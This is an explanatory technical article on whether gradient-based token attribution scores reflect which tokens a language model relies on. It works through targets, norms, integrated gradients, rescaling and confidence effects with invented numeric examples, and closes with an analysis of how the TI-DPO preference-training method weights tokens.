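# Whether gradient-based token attribution scores show which tokens a language model relies on

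## Tokens, gradients and what it means to rely on a token

Token attribution methods give each token in a text a score meant to show how much it contributed to a language model's output. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model takes in and produces. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) formally defines a token attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input, a set of sources within that input and the text the model generated from it, and returns one score per source. Many such methods compute the score from a gradient, the same kind of derivative used in training. Software then colours each token by its score, and people read the resulting heat map as showing what the model relied on.

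Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, tested that reading on a system that answers questions about photographs. They asked it "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" and it correctly answered "very". A gradient-based heat map strongly coloured only a few words, including "how" and "bricks". When the researchers changed some of the pale words, the system still answered "very", even to "how spherical are the white bricks" and "how fast are the bricks speaking". These answers confirmed what the heat map had only suggested, that the system relied too little on those words. Over the whole validation set, the system kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color". It kept about 44% with no question at all, so it was getting many of its answers from the image alone.

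### From tokens to a loss

That system chose among 3,000 fixed answers. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, by a procedure that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. The model first looks up each input token in a table and fetches its embedding, the vector of numbers that stands for that token. A stack of layers transforms these vectors and passes information from earlier positions to later ones. At the last position the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

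$$p(w)=\frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers usually use the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. A probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69 and a probability of 0.01 becomes −4.61. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the token that came next in the training text, averaged over all tokens.

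### Two gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each of a set of variables. Each slope is the rate at which a single output number would change if that variable changed slightly. Taking a gradient therefore requires choosing both the output number, called the target (such as a loss, log-probability or logit), and the variables.

Training uses gradients to update the parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size, each update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$. Attribution keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient, $\nabla_{x_i} f$, describes how the target $f$ would respond to a slight shift in $x_i$, the embedding of token $i$. It is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, and Ferrando and colleagues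 note that researchers commonly reduce it to one score by taking its length, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert$.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradient's Euclidean length is the largest change in the target that a tiny shift of fixed size in the token's embedding could cause. A token's score therefore depends on which target is chosen. In Llama 3.2, for example, Liu and colleagues traced the logit of "liberal" to the input token "Columbia" and the logit of "conservative" to "the South".

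### The DPO loss

Some training methods use both gradients at once, and the best-known example here builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simple way to train a model on human comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

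The prompt is $x$, the preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The loss is an average over all $N$ comparisons in the dataset. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen copy from before training. The difference between their logarithms, $\rho(y)$, shows how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that copy, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

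The two models start out identical, so $\rho$ is 0 for both responses, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.63. The gradient with respect to the parameters pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

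The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token has the same weight in the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces TI-DPO, which uses gradients with respect to the embeddings to give some tokens more weight.

### Reliance needs a change and an outcome

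The claim that a model relied on a token is counterfactual. It means that the output would have been different if the token had been different. The claim is incomplete unless it specifies how the token changes and which outcome is measured. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this structure in 26 explanation methods. Each method simulates removing parts of the input and involves choosing how to remove them, which model behaviour to observe and how to summarise the effect.

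In text, researchers can delete a token, which closes the gap and may leave a broken sentence, mask it with a neutral placeholder, or replace it with another word, as with "spherical" for "symmetrical". The choice can reverse a test's result. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the tokens that Llama 3.2 attended to most in a sentence-comparison task, removed the rest, and compared the result with keeping random tokens. The attended tokens did better in 86.4% of the comparisons when the researchers deleted the rest, but in only 42.6% when they filled the gaps with text from other examples.

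*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that supports a claim naming both parts. At one point in an answer, the model gave "complete" a probability of 14.4% and "significant" 12.1%. When the researchers deleted a single earlier "and", "complete" fell to 8.5% while "significant" stayed at 12.1%. The model relied on "and" in the sense that deleting it changed the most probable next token. Whether the answer as a whole depended on "and" is a separate question, which Jiang and colleagues measure by removing words from the prompt and recording the change in the average log-probability of the entire response.

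### Four outcomes that "importance" can refer to

People who call a token important may mean that it affects the next token, the final answer, the correctness of that answer, or what a human reader would prefer. In an invented example, the prompt is a word problem about Mia, who has 12 apples and gives away 5, and the model responds, "Obviously, Mia had 12 apples and gave away 5, so 7 are left." Editing one token and letting the model continue from there would likely have the following effects.

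| Edit | Next token | Final answer | Correctness | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "and" | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Replace "12" with "13" | Same ("apples") | Changes to 8 | Changes | Changes |
| Replace "Obviously" with "Well" | Same (a comma) | Same | Same | May change |

Correctness has its own column because an answer can change without its correctness changing. If the response had misread 5 as 6 and ended on 6, replacing the misread number with 4 would have changed the answer to 8, which is also wrong.

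Research on "critical tokens" measures how individual tokens affect whether a model's final answer is correct. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took wrong solutions to maths problems and had the model finish each one 64 times from every token onwards. They marked the first token after which no attempt succeeded, provided that fewer than 5% succeeded from any later point. In one solution this token was "owed", and making the model choose another word, such as "paid", made a correct answer much more likely. Across 100 wrong solutions from each of two datasets, banning the critical token raised the single-attempt success rate from zero to roughly 30%. The critical tokens differed from the errors that human annotators marked in 65% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other.

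*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from correct solutions instead, and counts a token as critical if every likely alternative in its place leads to a wrong answer. This definition also specifies both parts of the counterfactual, but it identifies tokens that keep a solution correct, whereas Lin and colleagues looked for tokens that ruin one. The definition matters even among tokens that ruin a solution. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) proposes a point earlier than Lin and colleagues' critical token, where the reasoning first collapses. Restarting just before that point corrected more answers than restarting before the critical token in 18 of 19 comparable settings.

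Human preference is even further removed from what the gradient measures, because it depends on a reader as well as on the model. Yang and colleagues refer to tokens with a decisive impact on human preferences, but they take the gradient of the largest next-token logit at the end of the response.

### Faithful scores and convincing scores

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Token scores are faithful to the extent that they match the model's actual reliance on each token. A heat map of these scores can therefore convince people even if it misrepresents which tokens the model relied on.

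Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighting that looked sensible and would make better decisions, even though none of it reflected how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of the explanation or human-provided correct answers. They also consider strict faithfulness unattainable in practice and propose treating it as a matter of degree, which may differ between tasks and even between single inputs.

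The "and" experiment shows the opposite case, in which a faithful map would look wrong. Jiang and colleagues gave annotators 150 words that the model, when asked, had classed as irrelevant, although deleting them had changed its top next-token prediction. The annotators judged 87% of these words superfluous to the reasoning, but a map faithful to next-token prediction would have to highlight them.

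Researchers often summarize comparisons of this kind with a correlation. The Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. It equals the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, and runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Basu and Chakraborty found correlations within 0.04 of zero between faithfulness and agreement with human highlighting, in three models on one task.

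### Generated tokens are outputs and inputs

Language models add a difficulty that the photograph system did not have, because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words before "noir" help to predict that an adjective comes next, so they should score highly if the question is about predicting the next token, but if the question is where the meaning came from, the answer is "black".

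Nguyen proposes that any set of scores come with an "attribution contract" that states five things: the model quantity whose change the scores explain, what stays fixed, which output is being explained, how the model generates it, and which tokens can receive a score. To measure what happens without a contract, Nguyen used 120 factual questions and a small open model, OLMoE. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the total score, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%, with the rest going to formatting tokens. A reader who sees low scores on the prompt and concludes that it hardly mattered commits what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. For example, if a summary contains an invented fact and most of the score falls on the summary's own words, the reader's attention is drawn to how the model continues its text, and they may overlook the source passage that triggered the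 invention.

Making the generated tokens ineligible also reordered the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.63 and shared only 56% of their top five tokens on average.

The choice of target had a similar effect. Nguyen scored the same output token by its logit, its log-probability and its probability, and the resulting rankings correlated at between 0.47 and 0.62. The logit concerns one token alone, while the log-probability also depends on the logits of all its competitors:

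$$\nabla \log p(w) = \nabla z_w - \sum_v p(v)\,\nabla z_v$$

Part of the disagreement comes from the attribution method, though. Nguyen used integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. For a plain gradient at the real input, $\nabla p(w) = p(w)\,\nabla\log p(w)$, so the gradients of probability and log-probability differ only by a factor common to all input tokens and rank those tokens identically, but the gradient of the logit can still rank them differently.

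## How a gradient becomes a score for each token

Computing a gradient score for each token requires choosing a target to differentiate, the embeddings at which to take the derivative, a way to reduce each token's derivative from a vector to a number, and a way to rescale those numbers. Two heat maps labeled "gradient" can differ in any of these choices, and the differences can reverse the ranking of the tokens.

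### The target

Many early tools used the training loss. *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), a toolkit for explaining language-processing models, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token. Computing the loss requires a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model would have written "Lyon", the scores show which tokens affect the probability of "Paris" and may reveal little about why the model prefers "Lyon".

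The alternative is to score the model's own answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens the model wrote and uses the total as the target. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, this gives each prompt token one score for the whole answer. For a given text, this total and the loss differ only by a constant factor, so their gradients have the same relative lengths. Scoring the model's own answer instead of someone else's text can change those relative lengths.

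A researcher can also use the largest logit at one position as the target, as Yang and colleagues do in TI-DPO. This choice requires no reference answer. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a token can have a large effect on a logit and no effect on the prediction. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), which traces credit through the model without gradients, deals with this by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. Yin and Neubig's contrastive target, also used in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), instead subtracts the score of one named alternative. Unlike a single logit, it can address why a model wrote "has" rather than "have".

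The target can also be a shift in the whole distribution over next tokens. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Liu and colleagues point out that its gradient would give every token a score of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when the input is unchanged, and the slope there is zero. They use the curvature at that minimum instead. From the logits, they work out which direction of change in the model's final internal vector would alter the distribution fastest, then measure how strongly each input embedding can move the vector in that direction.

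### The derivative at each embedding

Once the model has computed the target, software works backwards through the layers with the chain rule. One backward pass gives the gradient at every input embedding. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. Deleting tokens one at a time is much slower because it takes one run of the model per token, plus one for the original text (Bastings and Filippova, 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room*). A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore needs 1,001 runs.

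A derivative is fast to compute, but it treats the embedding as a point that can move freely. The vocabulary contains only a finite number of embeddings, so a slight shift almost always leads to a point that doesn't represent any token.

Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. The gradient is the same for the embedding and for the sum, because the same shift in either has the same effect. But the choice between the embedding and the sum matters for methods that multiply the gradient by the input.

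### From a vector to a number

The simplest score is the gradient's norm, which measures its size and ignores its direction. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It measures the largest effect that a tiny shift of fixed length can have on the output. The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, and it measures the largest effect when every coordinate can move by up to the same tiny amount. Neither norm can be negative, so a norm cannot separate tokens that support the output from tokens that count against it.

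Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f\cdot x_i=\sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\,x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$ of the embedding of token $i$. The result estimates how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant along the way.

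An invented model with two-dimensional embeddings shows how these scores can disagree. It reads the tokens "iced" and "tea" and computes the logit of "cold" as

$$f=3a_1+4a_2+b_1b_2$$

The embedding of "iced" is $(a_1,a_2)=(-2,3)$ and that of "tea" is $(b_1,b_2)=(1,4)$, so the logit is 6 + 4 = 10. The gradient is (3, 4) at "iced" and $(b_2,b_1)=(4,1)$ at "tea".

| Score | "iced" | "tea" | Ranked first |
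|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 7 | 5 | "iced" |
| L2 norm | 5 | 4.12 | "iced" |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 8 | "tea" |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 4 | "iced" |

Both norms rank "iced" first, but gradient times input ranks "tea" first. Setting the embedding of "iced" to zero would lower the logit by 6, as gradient times input predicts. Doing the same to "tea" would lower it by 4, half the predicted amount, because the slope falls as the embedding shrinks.

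*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the disagreement by separating local methods, which describe the effect of tiny changes, from global methods, which describe a feature's effect compared with a baseline. Its example is a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C=1.05x_1+10x_2$. The gradient is larger for the second investment, which returns far more per unit. But if an investor has put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 and the second 10,000. Bastings and Filippova call the local quantity sensitivity and the global one saliency, and argue that a model can be sensitive at a position even if the word there didn't matter much.

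Researchers also use the name "gradient times input" for different calculations. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) multiplies the gradient and input entry by entry, but then takes a norm of the products instead of adding them. In the example, the products are (−6, 12) for "iced" and (4, 4) for "tea", with L2 norms of 13.4 and 5.7. This puts "iced" back in first place, because −6 and 12 no longer partly cancel.

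### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients partly because the gradient at the input can be zero even when the input has changed the output. Their method starts from a baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way. For a token, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\sum_j (x_{ij}-x'_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

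where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of zeros, the gradient at "tea" grows steadily from (0, 0) to (4, 1). Its average is (2, 0.5), and multiplying by the embedding (1, 4) gives 2 + 2 = 4.

The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the total change in the target:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

Here 6 + 4 equals the full change of 10, but the gradient-times-input scores add up to 14. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of attribution methods, lists gradient times input as complete only when the function is linear.

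Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how to divide it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to the input of 1, while the Shapley–Shubik method from economics assigns half to each input. Both divisions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. They also argued that only methods that accumulate gradients along a path can satisfy completeness and three other requirements. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the supporting theorem came from work on cost sharing, where functions never decrease, and that the claim as stated is false for neural networks but holds with another requirement.

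The baseline is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for text, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid input. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a baseline nor a gradient. It compares the log-probability of the response given the full prompt with its log-probability when one prompt token could be any token in the vocabulary, weighting each possibility by the probability the model assigns it in that context.

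Software replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check this and add steps if necessary. More steps do not always help, as Nguyen found with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The median error in the total was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, because the model kept switching sub-networks along the path and the gradient does not reflect these jumps. When Nguyen held the selection of sub-networks fixed, the error fell steadily to 17% at 200 steps. The error was only weakly related to how well the ranking did when Nguyen removed or restored tokens (correlations of −0.26 and −0.22), so a large error does not make the scores worthless.

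### The same model with different embeddings

Rescaling a model's embeddings can change the gradient norms even when the model's output stays the same. Gradient times input avoids this weakness. Suppose an engineer multiplies the second coordinate of every embedding by 10 and divides the matching weights in the next layer by 10. (In a real transformer, every later component that reads the embedding would need the same correction.) The model still gives the same output for every text. In the example, the embeddings become (−2, 30) and (1, 40), and the gradients become (3, 0.4) and (4, 0.1).

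The L2 norms are now 3.03 for "iced" and 4.00 for "tea", so the ranking has reversed. Gradient times input still gives −6 + 12 = 6 and 4 + 4 = 8, because the factor of 10 in the embedding cancels the factor of one tenth in the gradient. Integrated gradients also stay the same if the baseline changes in the same way as the embeddings. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) shows this with a model that predicts house prices in New Taipei City from six features. Normalising the data made the inputs look quite different but did not change the attributions.

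The rescaled model computes the same function of the tokens as the original but a different function of the embeddings, so its gradients with respect to the embeddings can differ. This is consistent with what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function have the same gradients, because the property applies here only to functions of the embeddings. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) likewise treats input gradients as unaffected by changes in how a network represents a fixed function. The size of a gradient norm therefore depends partly on the scale that training happened to give the embeddings.

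Gradient times input has the opposite weakness. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports that adding a constant to an image classifier's inputs, and correcting for it inside the network, changes gradient times input but not the gradient. In the "iced tea" model, adding 2 to the second coordinate of both embeddings and subtracting it in the next layer changes the scores from 6 and 8 to 14 and 10, which reverses the ranking again but leaves the gradient norms unchanged.

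### Rescaling the scores

Raw scores have no natural unit, so researchers usually rescale them before displaying them or using them as token weights. Min–max rescaling sends the lowest score in a text to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$s_i'=\frac{s_i-\min_k s_k}{\max_k s_k-\min_k s_k}$$

Min-max scaling turns the highest score into 1 and the lowest into 0, however close together they are. L2 norms of 5 and 4.12 become 1 and 0, so a reader could easily conclude that "tea", which scored 4.12, made no difference. Dividing each norm by their sum gives 0.55 and 0.45, which preserves the ratio between them.

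Dividing scores by their sum works badly when they can be negative. Scores of 6 and −5 add up to 1, so dividing by their sum leaves them unchanged, and scores of 6 and −6 add up to 0, so the division is impossible. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) divides by the sum of the absolute values instead, while Chen and colleagues divide by the sum of the positive scores. Min–max rescaling can be applied to signed scores, but it turns 6, 0 and −5 into 1, 0.45 and 0. A token with no effect then appears moderately important, and one that counted strongly against the output appears irrelevant.

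Top-k selection keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and discards the rest, along with any information about how close a token's score was to the cutoff. Like the other two methods, it never ranks a lower-scoring token above a higher-scoring one in the same text. But all three remove the overall level of the scores, so a rescaled score of 0.8 may come from very different gradients in different texts.

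The rescaled scores also depend on which tokens are included. In Nguyen's test on OLMoE, much of the score that went to formatting tokens fell on the marker that opens the sequence, which carries no content. If such a marker has the highest score, min–max rescaling can push the scores of all the actual words towards zero.

### How the model's confidence enters the gradient

When the target is the cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient also depends on how confident the model is. Let $r$ be the reference token and $p_v$ the probability of token $v$. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss at one output position gives

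$$L=-\log p_r=-z_r+\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to a logit $z_v$ is $e^{z_v}$ divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is $p_v$. The term $-z_r$ contributes −1 for the reference token and nothing for the others. The chain rule then gives the gradient at the embedding of input token $i$:

$$\nabla_{x_i}L=\sum_v\big(p_v-\mathbf{1}[v=r]\big)\,\nabla_{x_i}z_v$$

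where $\mathbf{1}[v=r]$ is 1 for the reference token and 0 otherwise. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and the reference were "yes" with probability $p$, this would become

$$\nabla_{x_i}L=(1-p)\,\big(\nabla_{x_i}z_{\text{no}}-\nabla_{x_i}z_{\text{yes}}\big)$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.5 when the model is evenly split and 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the same change in the logits produces a gradient 50 times smaller in the confident model. With a full vocabulary, the factor is still $1-p_r$, but an average of the gradients of all the competing tokens, weighted by their probabilities, replaces the gradient of "no".

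For a single output position, every input token's gradient contains the same factor, which cancels when a researcher divides by the sum or applies min–max rescaling. Each output position has its own factor, so the factors do not cancel when the researcher averages gradients over many positions.

Suppose a model answers a question about Mia and her 12 apples, and its answer contains one token with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.99. The factor, one minus the probability, is 0.5 for the first token and 0.01 for the second. Without the factor, the gradient for the prompt token "Mia" has length 1 at the uncertain position and 10 at the confident one, while the gradient for "12" has lengths 2 and 1. Suppose also that each prompt token's two gradients point in the same direction. Their average lengths are then 5.5 for "Mia" and 1.5 for "12", so "Mia" ranks first. The cross-entropy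 gradients include the factor, and their averages are (0.5 × 1 + 0.01 × 10) / 2 = 0.30 for "Mia" and (0.5 × 2 + 0.01 × 1) / 2 = 0.51 for "12", so "12" ranks first. Oh and Schuler warn that when the model is nearly certain, gradient norms of the log-probability systematically understate the importance of every context token, which could be a particular problem for large, well-trained models.

Changing the target to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, removes the factor. The log-odds compare the reference token with all its competitors together. If there are only two possible tokens, they equal the difference between the two logits. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proves that, at each output position, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $1-p$ times that of the log-odds loss, so the two point in the same direction. It also shows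 that, with respect to the logits, the length of the log-odds gradient always lies between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, while that of the cross-entropy gradient shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

Yu and colleagues tested the change on the different problem of finding which training documents taught a model a fact. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each one. The methods they compared score a document with gradients with respect to the model's parameters, averaged over all the document's tokens, so the factor does not cancel.

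In one setting, 50 documents taught each fact, and the researchers added misleading documents that copied the wording of the test questions. They measured what share of the 50 correct documents a method placed in its top 50. A simple method that takes the dot product of two gradients found 1% of them with cross-entropy. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, replacing cross-entropy with log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six methods and all the settings, making both changes improved the result by 35 to 72 percentage points.

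Switching from cross-entropy to log-odds also changed which tokens received high scores. In one document about an invented rule for sorting objects into queues, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the objects' names, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds gave the highest scores to the words for the outcome, and the document rose to 12th.

Log-odds also helped on an existing benchmark, where Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy it lost. With TRAK, a widely used method, the largest removal reduced accuracy by 8% using the original score and by 40% using log-odds. Selecting the top ten tokens mattered much less on this benchmark, changing the accuracy loss by at most six points in either direction.

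These experiments score training documents, not prompt tokens, and every test question has a one-token answer. They are strong evidence that the factor can obscure useful information when gradients are averaged over many positions, but they do not establish that log-odds would give more faithful scores for prompt tokens. Removing the factor also changes what the scores for a prompt measure. Cross-entropy gives more weight to the parts of an answer that the model was unsure about, whereas log-odds can give a predictable comma as much weight as the number that determines whether the answer is correct.

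## Gradient scores as training weights: the TI-DPO method

TI-DPO turns gradient scores into weights that set how much each token of a response counts when the method updates the model. Yang and colleagues gave an oral presentation on it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They developed it because DPO gives every token equal weight. If someone asks what to do about a headache and prefers the response that recommends medical attention, the preference probably depends on a few words such as "medical", not on "that" or "is".

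At each training step, the method scores the tokens of both responses with a gradient and converts the scores into weights. It then multiplies each token's term in the DPO loss by its weight and adds a triplet loss.

### Weighting the DPO loss

The quantity $\rho(y)$ in the DPO loss, the change in a response's log-probability since training began, is a sum with one term per token:

$$\delta_t(y)=\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid c_t)$$

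Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $c_t$ stands for the prompt and all the response tokens before that position. The term is positive if training has made the token more probable. TI-DPO gives each term a weight, so the loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t w_t^{w}\,\delta_t(y_w)-\sum_t w_t^{l}\,\delta_t(y_l)\Big]\Big)$$

where $w_t^{w}$ and $w_t^{l}$ are the weights in the preferred and the rejected response.

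Suppose training has raised the log-probability of "promptly" by 0.4 and lowered that of "that" by 0.4. In DPO the two changes cancel. Yang and colleagues report weights of 1.00 and 0.02 for these two words. With those weights, the sum is 0.4 − 0.008 = 0.392, so the loss reflects almost the full increase for "promptly". In the parameter update, the gradient for "promptly" also gets a coefficient 50 times as large as the one for "that".

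Other methods weight the same loss with different scores. TIS-DPO uses the difference between the probabilities that two contrasting models assign to a token. AttentionPO uses attention, the numbers that set how much a transformer draws on each earlier position. Yang and colleagues argue that probability differences become biased when the two models behave inconsistently, and present the gradient as a more direct measure of a token's effect. Computing the gradient requires an extra backward pass per response, which roughly doubles the training time.

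The triplet loss doesn't use the token weights at all. During training, the model writes a third response, $a$, called the anchor. The loss compares the anchor's per-token terms with those of the two responses in the dataset:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_t[\delta_t(a)-\delta_t(y_w)]^2-\sum_t[\delta_t(a)-\delta_t(y_l)]^2+m\Big)$$

The loss is zero only if the anchor is closer to the preferred response than to the rejected one by at least the margin $m$. It compares responses position by position, so the anchor's fifth token is compared with the preferred response's fifth token, whatever the two words are. Yang and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.1 and add it to the weighted DPO loss.

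### Two definitions of the weights

The paper's definition of the weights has changed since its first version, from May 2025. That version averaged the gradients of the response's log-probabilities with respect to the embeddings, took the L1 norm for each token and rescaled the norms with min–max normalization.

In the third version, the target is the largest logit at the end of the response. The score $I_t$ is still an L1 norm, but the method now divides it by the sum of all the scores and mixes in a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that peaks in the middle of the text:

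$$w_t=\lambda\,\frac{I_t}{\sum_k I_k}+(1-\lambda)\exp\left(-\frac12\left(\frac{t-\mu}{s}\right)^2\right)$$

For a text of $T$ tokens, with positions numbered from 0, the centre $\mu$ is $(T-1)/2$ and the width $s$ is $T/4$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts, and Yang and colleagues use 0.7.

The new target is much narrower than the old one. The preferred response to the headache question is a single sentence that ends with the advice to "seek medical attention promptly and avoid self-medicating", and the most probable next token would be something like a full stop or an end-of-response marker. "Promptly" therefore gets a high score if shifting its embedding would strongly affect the logit of that token. This calculation uses neither a reward nor the label that records which response people preferred, although Yang and colleagues describe critical tokens as those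 with a significant impact on the reward. The label comes in later, when the loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other.

The score also measures how much "promptly", as an input, affects a later prediction, whereas the weight multiplies a term for how probable "promptly" is as an output. A word can strongly affect what follows even when the model already gives it a high probability and needs no further training to produce it.

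The definition differs between the two versions, but the benchmark scores and the example token weights are identical, so it is unclear which definition produced them.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for adding the Gaussian. First, gradient scores are noisy, and a fixed curve gives the weights a stable baseline, which is sensible for a training method. Second, they cite research showing that language models use information in the middle of a long text less than information at the start or end, and they want to stop training from neglecting the middle of the response. This second reason conflicts with reading the weights as a measure of reliance. If a model does rely less on the middle, a faithful score should be lower there, but the Gaussian is meant to raise it.

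### How much of a weight comes from the gradient

The formula adds two quantities on very different scales. The gradient scores add up to 1 over the whole text, so in a response of 100 tokens they average 0.01. The Gaussian, as printed, has a height of 1 in the middle and 0.14 at either end, and it averages about 0.60. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the mean weight is

$$0.7\times 0.01+0.3\times 0.60\approx 0.19$$

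Only 0.007 of this, or about 4%, comes from the gradient. However, Yang and colleagues call the printed Gaussian "unnormalized" and describe the result as a mixture of two distributions, which suggests they meant to divide the Gaussian by its sum as well. If so, the mean weight is 0.01, and 70% of it comes from the gradient.

The two readings produce different methods, as a comparison of two tokens in the 100-token response shows.

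| | Gaussian as printed | Gaussian divided by its sum |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Share supplied by the gradient | 4% | 70% |
| Middle token with an average gradient score | 0.307 | 0.012 |
| First token with ten times the average score | 0.112 | 0.071 |

With the Gaussian as printed, the weights would depend mostly on position, since the first token would need about 38% of the text's total gradient score to match the weight of an average token in the middle.

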